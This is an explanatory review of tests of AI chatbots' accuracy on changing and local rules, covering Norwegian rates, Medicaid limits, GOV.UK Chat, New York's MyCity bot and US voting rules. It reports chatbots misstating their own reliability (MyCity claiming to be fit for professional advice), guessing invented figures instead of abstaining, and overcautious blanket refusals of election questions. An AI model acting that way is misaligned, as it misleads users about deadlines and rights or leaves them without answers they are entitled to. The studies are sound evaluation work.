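Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that staff at the British fact-checking charity ask leading chatbots the same questions every day, which can show changes that a single round of questions would miss. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, gives the first results, covering ten weeks and 22 questions. Some questions were simple, and others were on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. If every question was asked daily throughout, each chatbot gave about 1,540 answers. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from the same week, appears to cover this study and names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

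People, not a model judge, marked the answers. They used five criteria:

- whether the claims are accurate
- whether the chatbot cites good sources and admits uncertainty
- whether the information is current
- whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings
- whether the answer is balanced and supports informed participation in public life

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims on the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

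The study asked only 22 questions, too few to give a general error rate for rules, but it is useful because it repeated them. A person who asks only on the Sunday can't tell that the answer would be different on the Monday. Developers could have a chatbot answer the same question several times behind the scenes and refer the person to an office if the answers differ. This would catch unstable guesses but miss an outdated figure that the model repeats every time.

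### What referral costs

Some developers have already tried having their chatbots decline whole subjects. The Reuters Institute's *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-Checks* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini often declined questions about the 2024 British general election that other chatbots answered. It also cites a 2023 investigation that found Microsoft's Copilot gave both wrong and evasive answers about Swiss and German elections, so a chatbot that evades some questions can still get others wrong.

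The main objection to referral is that many people won't get an answer from the official source. The office may be closed or the queue long, and the person's deadline may be that night. They may also have turned to a chatbot because the official page didn't help. Majithia and colleagues point out that one gov.uk page can contain many conditions because it has to serve everyone, while a chatbot can adapt the information to the reader's language and education. They accept that a chatbot that abstains too often is of little use.

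Whether referral is worthwhile depends on how many people reach the official source and how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Suppose 100 people each ask a question of a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time. If it refers them all to an office, 70 get through, and the staff answer 95 percent of those correctly. It could instead refer only the 20 people whose questions look doubtful, including 8 of the 10 it would answer wrongly. If each of those 20 has the same 70 percent chance of getting through, the expected results are as follows.

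| Policy | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Refer everyone | 66.5 | 3.5 | 30 |
| Refer the 20 doubtful cases | 91.3 | 2.7 | 6 |

On these invented figures, referring everyone is better than answering everyone only if a wrong answer does at least 4.6 times as much harm as no answer. That may be true for an eviction, but probably not for a parking permit. Referring only the doubtful cases gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either policy.

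But that assumes the chatbot can pick out its doubtful cases. If it chose the 20 at random, it would leave 8.7 people with wrong answers, and referral would again be worthwhile only above the ratio of 4.6. Models' confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right about obscure facts, so a developer may do better to refer people by type of question, such as those about local fees, eligibility for benefits or anything with a legal deadline.

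A chatbot that refers people to official sources also has to pick the right office. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, which it isn't. A model that makes this mistake could refer her to the wrong agency too.

### Are human advisers more accurate?

Referral helps only if the office gives better answers than the chatbot, and its staff make mistakes too. They may misunderstand the caller, rely on old guidance or answer a simpler question than the one the caller asked. Majithia and colleagues didn't put the CitizenQuery-UK questions to human advisers, so their results don't show whether advisers would answer them better than chatbots.

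CitizenQuery-UK scores can't fairly be compared with the results of an audit of a tax or benefits helpline. Such an audit typically has callers put prepared questions to the staff and marks each reply as right or wrong, so an adviser who correctly tells a caller the one thing they need to do passes. On CitizenQuery-UK, an adviser who correctly gave 5 of the reference answer's 14 facts, and nothing else, would have perfect precision (1) but low recall (0.36), for a score of only 0.53. A chatbot that buried the same 5 facts among 20 others could score higher if the judge was generous.

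A fair comparison would put the same questions to chatbots and official helplines in the same week and mark the replies the same way. It would count callers who never got through as well as chatbots that declined to answer. It would also let both ask clarifying questions, which may be a human adviser's greatest advantage. When a small charity asked about its tax deadline, Qwen3-32B gave the standard Self Assessment date without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. An official with access to the caller's file could often see such details without asking.

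### Referring someone without leaving them stuck

A chatbot can refer someone to an office and still help them. It can tell the benefit claimant that the answer depends on their circumstances, link to the official page and advise them to apply rather than assume they are ineligible. An unsuccessful claim would take some of their time, but they may lose months of payments if they don't apply.

A chatbot can sometimes suggest a step that is safe whichever version of the rule applies. In the German tenant's case, a signed letter satisfies both the old rule and the new one, so a chatbot unsure of the current text can recommend sending one straight away and checking the deadline with a tenants' association. This advice is useful only while the tenant can still object.

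## Are wrong answers old rules or invented ones?

If chatbots get rules wrong because they lack the current text, most of their wrong answers should be old rules. If the cause is that training rewards guessing, many of the answers should be rules that never existed anywhere. Outdated answers call for newer text, while invented ones also call for a model that expresses uncertainty instead of guessing.

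### The Norwegian test

In October 2026 Nicolaysen released *norregel*, the Norwegian test that sorts answers by each rule's dated history. A program extracted dated values from the open data of Lovdata, which publishes Norwegian law, and turned each into a question using a fixed template, such as how many kroner a given rate was on a given date. The answer is an amount of money in 553 of the 880 questions in the main analysis, a percentage in 319 and an age limit in 8. The models answered from memory and had to put the value alone on the last line.

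Another program checked that value against the rule's history. An answer counted as wrong if its value was neither the right one nor an earlier one. Some wrong answers were values that took effect only later, and the rest were not in the history. An answer without exactly one readable number counted as uninterpretable. The table shows how many answers of each kind there were in the first run.

| Model | Correct | Outdated | Later value | Not in the history | Uninterpretable |
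|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 411 | 57 | 49 | 359 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 354 | 57 | 41 | 319 | 109 |
| NB-Llama 8B | 75 | 11 | 10 | 180 | 604 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 43 | 827 |
| NorMistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 878 |

Opus 5.5 was correct on 46.7 percent of the questions, outdated on 6.5 percent and wrong on 46.4 percent. Of its 408 wrong values, 359 did not appear in the history of the rules, about six times the number of outdated ones.

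The 6.5 percent figure is low partly because some rules don't change from one year to the next. In 234 questions, an earlier value was the same as the right one, so a model that gave the old value was marked correct. On the 567 questions where the previous value was different, Opus 5.5 gave an outdated answer about 9 percent of the time.

A more important limitation is that nearly all the questions are about the past. Only one of those 567 concerned a value that took effect after Opus 5.5's stated cutoff. A typical outdated answer in this test gives the 2014 amount for 2015, and half of the model's outdated answers were out of date by no more than a year. The test therefore shows much more about how well a model remembers a rule's history than about how often a chatbot gives last year's figure to someone asking for today's.

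### Why 359 is an upper limit

The histories are incomplete because Nicolaysen's program accepted a year only if it could establish the date. In doubtful series, it also had to find the value and the name of the rate in the same clause. When a year failed these checks, the program cut the series there, and any value from before the cut is counted as not in the history.

The scoring is also strict, since two numbers match only if they are practically identical. An answer that rounded the right amount to the nearest hundred kroner would count among the 359, and so would one that gave the correct rate for a neighbouring provision, though neither number is invented in the ordinary sense. The answer key may also contain a few errors. A final check of 37 of the 880 questions found none, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of several percent.

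Feng's Medicaid test shows that a longer record of past limits can change how wrong answers are classified. When Feng compared wrong answers with only some of each state's past limits, 16 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers seemed to come from another state. When the record covered every year back to 2018, 6 of those 16 matched the state's own old limits. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 7 of 32 such answers did. For example, Sonnet 5.5 gave the limit for parents in Oklahoma as 41 percent of the poverty line, which is Iowa's current limit but was also Oklahoma's in 2018.

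The true number of invented values in the Norwegian test is therefore below 359, though probably still well above the number of outdated ones. The two would be equal only if more than 150 of the 359 were old values missing from the record.

### Percentages and amounts

Opus 5.5 answered 70.8 percent of the questions about percentages correctly, but only 32.9 percent of those about amounts of money. Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar gap, with 63.3 and 27.5 percent. Nicolaysen doesn't explain the gap, but a likely reason is that percentages tend to be short, round numbers that stay the same for years, while many amounts have five or six digits and change every year. That makes percentages easier to remember and to guess, so some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses. A chatbot's answer about an allowance in kroner therefore deserves less trust than its answer about a tax rate.

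### Rules that changed after the cutoff

If missing updates cause outdated answers, those answers should be more common for rules that changed after a model's cutoff. The first run couldn't test this because only Haiku 4.5 had enough questions about such rules, and it answered almost none of them. Nicolaysen therefore planned a second run and published the method before asking the models any questions.

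This test combined five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and two versions of Google's Gemma 4. It used only answers with a readable number. Of these, 115 were about values that took effect after the model's cutoff, and 1,877 were about earlier values. The share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for values after the cutoff, with a 95 percent interval from 7.7 to 28.9. On its face, this is good evidence that chatbots lack information about the law in force.

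But questions about newer values also have more old values that a wrong answer could match by chance. Questions about values from before the cutoff had about six different old values on average, and those about values from after it had eight to ten, depending on the model.

Suppose a rate is always a whole percentage from 1 to 20, and a model guesses it at random. If the rate has had six old values, the guess will match one of them 30 percent of the time. If it has had nine, that rises to 45 percent. The model would seem to give outdated answers more often for a rate with nine old values, even though it is guessing in both cases. If only the most recent old value counts as outdated, the chance is 5 percent for both.

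In a planned check of this kind, Nicolaysen counted only the most recent differing value as outdated, and the difference fell from 17.8 points to 3.9, with an interval from −3.6 to 12.7. Because that interval includes zero, Nicolaysen doesn't regard the finding as robust, although the other planned checks all supported it.

But the check may be too strict. A model whose knowledge of a subject stops two years before its stated cutoff will recall a value that is two or three versions old, and the stricter count ignores it. Across all the models in the second run, the most recent old value made up 56 percent of the outdated answers. If that share had been the same before and after the cutoff, the difference would have shrunk only to about 10 points, so the extra outdated answers after the cutoff were mostly older values. These could be guesses that happened to match one of many old values, or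 they could come from patchy knowledge of recent years, and this test can't distinguish between the two.

### What the uninterpretable answers hide

Haiku 4.5 appears to do very badly in the table, with 4 correct answers and 94.0 percent of its responses classed as uninterpretable. But that class includes both declining to answer, which may not be a fault, and answering in the wrong format.

In an appendix, Nicolaysen reports on a random sample of 30 uninterpretable answers from each of three models. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, read them without seeing the answer key. All 30 from Haiku 4.5 were refusals, so refusals very probably make up at least 88 percent of its uninterpretable answers. All 30 from Sonnet 4.6 were also refusals. Only 13 of the 30 from NB-Llama 8B, a small Norwegian model, were refusals. Another 9 contained a single value that the program had failed to read,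 and the rest gave several values or something else. A more lenient program recovered 113 of NB-Llama's answers, which raised its score from 8.5 to 11.5 percent correct.

Haiku 4.5 had therefore mostly abstained. Whether that was sensible depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each correct answer earns a point and each outdated or wrong one loses a point, Haiku 4.5 scores −45, Opus 5.5 −54 and Sonnet 4.6 −63. Opus 5.5 scores lower than Haiku 4.5 even though it got 407 more questions right. A model that never answered would score zero, which is higher than all three.

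Some models also abstained mainly where they had reason to. Opus 4.5 gave no readable number for 30 of the 36 values that took effect after its cutoff, but for only 39 of the 531 earlier ones. Its successor, Opus 4.6, has the same stated cutoff but gave a number for 35 of the 36. Nicolaysen also set aside 23 questions about 14 February 2027, which was still in the future. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 gave no numbers for these. Opus 5.5 gave numbers for eight, and none was right.

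### A Norwegian model and the model it came from

Further training on a country's own texts might help a model answer questions about that country's rules, or it might teach the model outdated rules. In November 2026 Nicolaysen compared Gemma 4 with Borealis 2, which the National Library of Norway had developed from Gemma 4, on 503 of the Norwegian questions. These questions were all about values that took effect by 1 January 2025.

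Both models gave a readable number on 411 of the 503 questions. Of these, only Borealis 2 gave an outdated answer on 10 and only Gemma 4 did on 11, a difference of −0.2 percentage points with an interval from −2.7 to 2.5. Borealis 2's further training had no meaningful effect on outdated answers, and it didn't make the model good at Norwegian rules. Over all 503 questions, Borealis 2 gave 14 correct answers, 25 outdated ones and 405 other wrong values, while Gemma 4 gave 23, 26 and 419. The two models differ in many aspects of their training, so the result doesn't show the effect of any one kind of training text.

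The uninterpretable answers again had different causes in the two models. Borealis 2 gave 59, and 49 of them were refusals. Gemma 4 gave 35, of which 26 lacked the required answer line and 9 were refusals.

Nicolaysen also ran two smaller Borealis models, and one of them matched some answers by accident. It gave only 41 different replies to 916 questions, repeating one of them 222 times, so it almost certainly wasn't recalling individual rules. It still gave 2 correct answers and 6 outdated ones on the 503 questions. Its outdated answers came to about 1 percent of those questions, compared with 5.6 percent of Gemma 4's readable answers, so such accidents don't necessarily explain most of the larger model's outdated answers.

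### Where old answers are common

Other tests have found far more outdated answers. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called evolveQA from two cloud-computing companies' product announcements and the World Health Organization's reports of disease outbreaks. They asked 12 models about facts that had changed over time, such as the number of regions where a service was available. The right answer for each model was the latest one before its cutoff, so that answer was already available when the developers collected the training data.

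Claude Sonnet 4 judged each reply against the current and earlier answers and labelled it correct, outdated or incorrect. Between 23 and 55 percent of replies were outdated, depending on the model and subject. On one company's announcements, for example, 30 percent of GPT-5-mini's replies were correct, 43 percent were outdated and 27 percent were otherwise wrong. The test covered 12 models, all now old. For all but two small open models, outdated answers outnumbered other errors on all three subjects.

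The models had often learned the newer fact as well. After giving an outdated answer, they picked the current one in 32 to 45 percent of cases, averaged by subject, when given the same question as multiple choice. Some of those picks were lucky guesses, but the result agrees with the Vietnamese finding that models that had learned of the reform still answered from the old map.

The sorting in evolveQA is less certain than in the Norwegian test. Nakshatri and colleagues checked a sample of 100 questions and found that 80 met all their quality standards. Some questions have several answers that are still valid, which makes it harder to tell an outdated answer from an incomplete one.

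In Vietnam, most of the wrong answers were old ones. Phan and Nguyen tested seven small models that had no information about the reform. Where both the ward and its province had changed, the models got at most 1 percent of questions right, and 88 to 95 percent of their answers followed the old map. As a control, the test included places that the reform had left alone. The models answered 73 to 91 percent of those questions correctly, so a general inability to handle Vietnamese addresses doesn't explain their errors.

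The Medicaid results from Feng fall in between. Sonnet 5.5 gave the same wrong answer both times on 51 questions. Of these answers, 22 were old limits from the same state and 11 matched nothing on record. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 16 and 15 out of 62. Most of the others were another state's limit. Old values were most common for the parents' limit, which some states set in dollars, so its value as a percentage of the poverty line changes every year.

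The tests used different methods, but the most likely explanation for such different results is how well the models had learned the old rule. Many pages give the old province of a Vietnamese town, so a model that missed the reform can repeat the old answer. The 2009 rate of a minor Norwegian levy may appear on only a handful of pages. A model that never learned any version of the rate has no outdated figure to give, so if it answers, it has to make one up. The theory of guessing predicts that models will also make up answers about facts that appear only once in the training text.

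The wording of the questions probably matters too. The Norwegian questions each state a date, which a model can use to choose between the versions of a rule it learned in training. In evolveQA and in most everyday questions, the user just asks what the rule is.

### Duties and procedures

These results only partly apply to questions about what someone has to do. The Norwegian test didn't even include deadlines, and a duty has no single value that a program could look up in a list. For example, an answer about how to give notice can be right about the form, outdated about the deadline and wrong about who must receive it.

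On questions about duties, models seem to misdescribe real laws more often than they invent laws. In the three-city test by Curran and colleagues, only 0.5 percent of responses named a law that didn't exist. The other errors were citations of nonexistent sections or false summaries of what the law provides. A false summary is harder to spot than an invented law, because a user who searches for the law will find that it exists.

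Rules stated in words can also change in ways that figures can't. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) sorts revisions of medical guidelines into 12 kinds, including changed thresholds, doses and procedures. The most common kind was a new recommendation, with 541 cases compared with 177 for the next most common. If legal duties change in a similar way, a chatbot with old information will often give an answer that leaves out a new requirement. The Norwegian scoring has no class for such an answer.

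The closest test in law comes from *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026), which uses 3,050 questions about Bangladeshi customs rules. From memory, GPT-5.2 correctly answered 46 percent of the questions asking which value applied to a situation on a given date, but only 28 percent of those asking why a rule had changed. With the source documents in the prompt, it reached 75 and 61 percent. Sobhani and colleagues didn't sort the errors into old rules and invented ones, so the proportions for duties and procedures remain unknown. In the German questions on superseded law, which include requirements and deadlines, models answering from memory mostly failed to apply the right version, but the marking didn't separate old rules from invented ones either.

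### Missing text or rewarded guessing

The Norwegian results fit the theory of guessing better than the idea that models are out of date. Opus 5.5 gave a readable number for 876 of the 880 questions and was right on fewer than half of them. Nearly all the questions concerned rules from before its cutoff, so newer training data would not have helped much. Still, the test doesn't show that training caused the guessing. The prompt required a value on the last line, and its fixed wording offered no way to decline, which pushes a model towards giving a number, although Haiku 4.5 declined anyway.

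The two explanations can also both be true. A model may lack the 2014 amount because of a gap in what it learned, and still give a figure because it tends to guess. Supplying the text addresses both problems, because it gives the model the right figure and removes the need to guess. In the French tax test by Cymbler and colleagues, dated retrieval left almost no errors of either kind.

Training a model to abstain would help less with outdated answers, because its training data may strongly support the old rule. It should help more with obscure amounts, for which the data offers little support, provided the model can detect when it is guessing.

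## How reliable are public chatbots on local and changing rules?

In the French tax test, models made almost no errors when they had the right text with its dates. But the researchers built the collection of texts themselves, and every question stated its date. A public chatbot depends on the pages its operator connected it to and whatever the user types.

Some public chatbots answer only from a set of official pages. New York City ran one for business owners, and the British government has built one called GOV.UK Chat. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude search the open web instead. Before the November 2026 US midterms, several organisations tested how well general chatbots explained voting rules.

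### New York City's chatbot

New York's chatbot opened in October 2023 on the city's MyCity website. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 of its web pages. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported on its answers about labour, housing and consumer law. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* describes replies that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All of these answers were wrong, though the rule on vouchers has rare exceptions.

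A knowledge cutoff is an unlikely explanation, at least for the answer about cash, because the city passed that law in 2020, three years before the chatbot opened. The reporters saw only the replies, so they couldn't tell whether the software had missed the right page, the model had misread it, or the collection had no page on the point. They also chose their own questions and gave no error rate, so their investigation shows that a chatbot with access to official pages can advise people to break the law, but not how often this one did.

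The chatbot also gave different answers to the same question. A tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord didn't make repairs, and the chatbot answered no. The Markup then asked twice in the same words, and both replies differed drastically from the lawyer's. By then the city had added a warning not to use the replies as legal or professional advice. But when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes.

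The city kept the chatbot running for almost two more years. Officials improved some of its answers and apparently narrowed the range of questions it would answer, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down, and its page sent visitors to the city's main website. City agencies have kept or expanded other uses of AI, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

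### GOV.UK Chat

An early version of the British government's chatbot also wasn't accurate enough overall for a government site, according to Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). It searched hundreds of thousands of GOV.UK pages and passed the most relevant ones to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Some pages were too long for the model, so it couldn't answer from them. A few answers contained made-up information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. Some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name, a danger with any official chatbot.

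The service has since run two public pilots, described in the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the government's phone app over four weeks. The latest version uses Anthropic's Claude models. Accuracy rose from 76 percent at the earliest measurement to 90 percent in March 2026, which the service credits to its data scientists and to better underlying models.

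Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers. They rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on gov.uk. Many of the answers that failed covered only part of the question, so the remaining 10 percent were not all false. For example, an answer that correctly explained who can get free childcare but ignored a question about when to apply would presumably fail.

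GOV.UK Chat declines questions that government guidance doesn't cover. In the web pilot, it also failed to answer some covered questions because of how users had phrased them, so the developers had it ask a clarifying question when the user's meaning is ambiguous. It now answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent accuracy applies to the answers it gives, out of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, 9 get an inaccurate or incomplete one and 12 get none.

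The organisation that built GOV.UK Chat measured these accuracy figures itself, and it did not publish the test questions or separate results for tax, benefits and visas. It also reports that the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no numbers for those assistants.

User satisfaction hardly changed, from just under 65 percent in the first experiment to 64 percent in the latest pilot. The surveys were small, with 157 and 45 responses, and the newer chatbot took an average of 10.7 seconds per answer, which may have annoyed some people. Even so, a developer who relied on satisfaction surveys would have seen no sign that accuracy had improved.

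The contrast with MyCity suggests that a chatbot tied to official pages can work much better with a newer model, clarifying questions and repeated checking. But the two chatbots faced different tasks, since GOV.UK mostly covers national rules, while a New York business has to follow city, state and federal law. The 90 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well GOV.UK Chat's design would handle questions about a council's permit fees.

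### Six models in ten states

Voting rules are a good test of general chatbots because they differ by state, change between elections and have an official answer. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, published a detailed review, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, in September 2026. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. All six models could search the web.

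Fifteen of the 20 questions were the kind an ordinary voter might ask, such as whether they can vote by mail. Eight of those 15 dealt with the particular state's procedures or recent changes. The remaining five of the 20 were leading questions based on false or disputed claims, such as claims about noncitizen voting. The models refuted these claims about 90 percent of the time in both languages and affirmed them only 1 to 2 percent of the time.

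For each ordinary question, the researchers wrote a complete answer from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and possible changes to the law. A language model then compared each reply with this reference and flagged likely faults. Seven analysts made the final decision. A reply counted as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who relied on it could still have a ballot rejected or miss a deadline.

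Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, about 6 percent were outdated and about 6 percent were inaccurate in some other way. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89 percent of its answers accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84 percent. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark all scored between 61 and 66 percent.

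So outdated answers were about as common as other inaccurate ones, whereas in the Norwegian test they were much rarer. But the other inaccurate answers included conditional outcomes presented as automatic, as well as invented rules. Twenty percent of DeepSeek's English answers were outdated, which accounts for about 30 of the roughly 54 outdated answers from all six models. In 36 replies, DeepSeek treated 2025 as the current election cycle. A model that has the year wrong may also search for the wrong year's rules.

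De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because they had recently changed their rules, had lawsuits pending or had a history of controversy, so a national sample would probably have produced fewer errors.

### Rules that had recently changed

For four questions, 7 to 9 of the 12 answers (six models in two languages) were outdated or inaccurate, far more than for the rest. One of them was about Arizona, where election officials check the signature on a mail ballot and the voter has a few days to resolve a mismatch. Every model except Gemini gave the deadline as five business days after the election, but a temporary law had changed it to five calendar days for the elections of 2024 to 2026. For the election on Tuesday 3 November 2026, the deadline was therefore Sunday the 8th rather than Tuesday the 10th, so a voter who relied on the outdated answer could have been two days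 late.

In Pennsylvania the outdated answer was stricter than the current rule. Each of the six models stated in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong. A court had ruled in 2025 that this alone can't disqualify a valid ballot. Dating the envelope because of the old rule does no harm, but a voter who has already mailed an undated one may wrongly believe that their vote won't count.

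Minnesota used to require an absentee voter's witness to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. Since 2024, any adult US citizen can be the witness. Models often gave the old requirement, which could deter a student whose only available witness is a roommate from another state.

The pattern of errors suggests why web search wasn't enough. In Arizona, no model was accurate and complete on more than 70 percent of questions, and the best and worst models were only 23 percentage points apart. De la Fuente and colleagues infer that up-to-date information was hard for any model to find. Scores ranged from 30 to 83 percent in Ohio and from 27 to 87 percent in North Carolina, so the information was available but the weaker models failed to find it or use it properly. Better official web pages would help most in Arizona, while better models would help most in Ohio and North Carolina.

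### How the question affects the answer

Models often left out a rule when asked a broad question, even if they could state it when asked directly. Utah requires voters to write four identifying digits on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the question was specifically about the digits, 10 of 12 replies mentioned this alternative. On three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 replies mentioned the digits at all, and only 4 of those 9 explained the alternative. Voters who haven't heard of the requirement can't ask about it directly, so they are less likely to get the information, even though they need it most.

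The models also did worse when asked in Spanish. Only 55 percent of their Spanish answers were accurate and complete, 16 points fewer than in English. Omissions explain almost two thirds of the drop, although the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. When asked whether people could vote by mail, the models gave an accurate and complete answer 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped only 7 points from English to Spanish, while Muse Spark, DeepSeek and Gemini each dropped more than 20.

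Models also did badly when they apparently didn't search. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than a tenth of those in Spanish were. This doesn't prove that searching would have fixed them, since models may skip the search on particular kinds of question. But it fits the German test, in which ChatGPT-5.1 could choose whether to search and gained little from having the option.

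Among answers that cited sources, neither the number of citations nor how official they were was a reliable sign of a better answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the two most accurate models, but government sites supplied 95 percent of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38 percent of Gemini's, and Gemini cited three times as many pages.

### The October study and Anthropic's objection

Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven products on real voters' questions for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the results the day before the election (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). According to Bot Mutiny, 13.9 percent of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent were faulty in ways that could have misled a voter.

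Accuracy varied more between chatbots than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The other four products (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) were wrong about 7 percent of the time on average, assuming all seven products answered the same number of questions. In one error, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. This is among the most harmful mistakes a chatbot can make about voting, because a voter who believes it may miss the real deadline.

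Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface developers use to connect their software to a model. Some of the safeguards in the Claude app may therefore not have been active. The non-profit replied that it had tested Claude through both the API and the web and found the answers comparable.

The objection is reasonable in principle. A consumer app adds its own standing instructions and may add official election information, so an API answer can differ from what a voter would see. The reply only partly resolves this, because the organisation whose results were in dispute ran the comparison itself. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue also used APIs for every model except Meta's, and GPT-5.5 still scored 25 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Using APIs can't by itself explain that gap, unless Anthropic's app adds much more than OpenAI's.

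### Matching an address to a district

Some errors arise because the rule or the ballot depends on exactly where someone lives. For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six chatbots for voter guides to addresses in every county in the United States and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Each guide was supposed to list every race and candidate on the ballot at that address, which requires knowing the address's congressional district.

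The chatbots named no district in 48 percent of the guides. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ each named the wrong district for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode made the fewest errors, but only because they usually didn't name a district.

Web search is poorly suited to finding which congressional district an address is in. One county can contain parts of several districts, and a page about the county can't show which side of a boundary a particular house is on. Software has to convert the address into coordinates and check them against the official boundaries. Many other local rules raise the same difficulty, including those for planning zones and parking-permit areas.

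A wrong district can also lead to further errors. Google's AI Mode assigned a voter's address in Maryland's 4th District to the 5th, then listed Representative Steny Hoyer as facing a Republican challenger there. Hoyer had announced his retirement in January and wasn't running.

Chatbots handle a question better when the address is obviously missing. *AI and Elections* (2026), a study by the American non-profit States United, asked for the closest polling place in a state without giving an address. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in 88.2 percent of its replies to this question, compared with 33.6 percent of its replies to other questions. Schaul and Duncan gave an address, which may have led the chatbots to produce a guide without checking the district on an official site.

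### Relying on faulty websites

Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors to the websites the chatbots cited. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT used myvotega.com, which listed the county in the wrong congressional district. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated. Its owner described it as a small test version and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited it. Another site, written largely by AI tools, was among the chatbots' most common sources.

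One model's mistake can spread to another through web search. If a language model writes the wrong district on a web page and a search engine indexes the page, a second model can repeat the error and cite the page as its source. The citation may make the user trust the wrong answer more.

De la Fuente and colleagues found a better mix of sources, with government sites making up 60 percent of the citations for ordinary voters' questions. The difference probably comes partly from the questions. State websites explain voting procedures on ordinary pages that a search engine can index, but voters usually have to enter an address in an official tool to see their own ballot. Search engines can find ballot information in unofficial voter guides instead. States United also found that chatbots relied on unofficial sources when it asked who was running for governor and other state offices. ChatGPT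 cited more than five Wikipedia pages per reply on average, and the chatbots almost never linked to a state election site.

Developers have tried to solve this by giving chatbots official data directly. OpenAI announced in a 20 October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works was available in ChatGPT. Democracy Works compiles registration deadlines, voting locations and other requirements with state and local officials and watches for changes. Anthropic announced a similar partnership. In effect, each company added a small official collection to a chatbot that otherwise searches the web.

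The partnerships did not prevent the errors that Schaul and Duncan found. A feed of deadlines and requirements can correct a wrong registration date, but it won't necessarily list the candidates for a district or show which district an address is in. Most of the chatbots' guides included a warning or pointed to a state lookup tool, but often below hundreds of words of partly wrong information.

### Rules that get less attention than elections

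Elections are probably a favourable case for chatbots that search the web, because election officials, non-profits and journalists all publish voting guides, and developers make special efforts before a national election. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to civic procedures with less coverage. A town's rule about shed permits, for example, may have one official page and no newspaper article explaining it.

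The available tests on benefits support that caution. In the Medicaid test, models sometimes gave another state's income limit, though they were answering without a search, which might have corrected them. The audit of legal research tools by Afane and colleagues is stronger evidence because those tools do search the law. Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI, which lawyers pay to use, did not do much better than guessing on state unemployment insurance.

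Employment and tenancy rules add another difficulty that voters rarely face, because several levels of government may regulate tips or rent at once. The MyCity errors about tips and housing vouchers involved such rules.

### Why the error rates cannot be ranked

The table shows how much the tests differ. The rates are shares of answers unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Test | Questions | Period | What counts as a failure | Rate (%) |
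|---|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | Registration and election dates in six states | September and October 2025 | Any verifiable factual error | 6.9 (Google AI), 8.2 (ChatGPT) |
| States United, second round | A wider range of voting questions, mostly on three states | January and February 2026 | Any verifiable factual error | 0 |
| Government Digital Service | National government guidance | Published March 2026 | Missing any standard for published content | 10 |
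| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Voting rules in ten states with changing or disputed rules | June 2026 | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29 |
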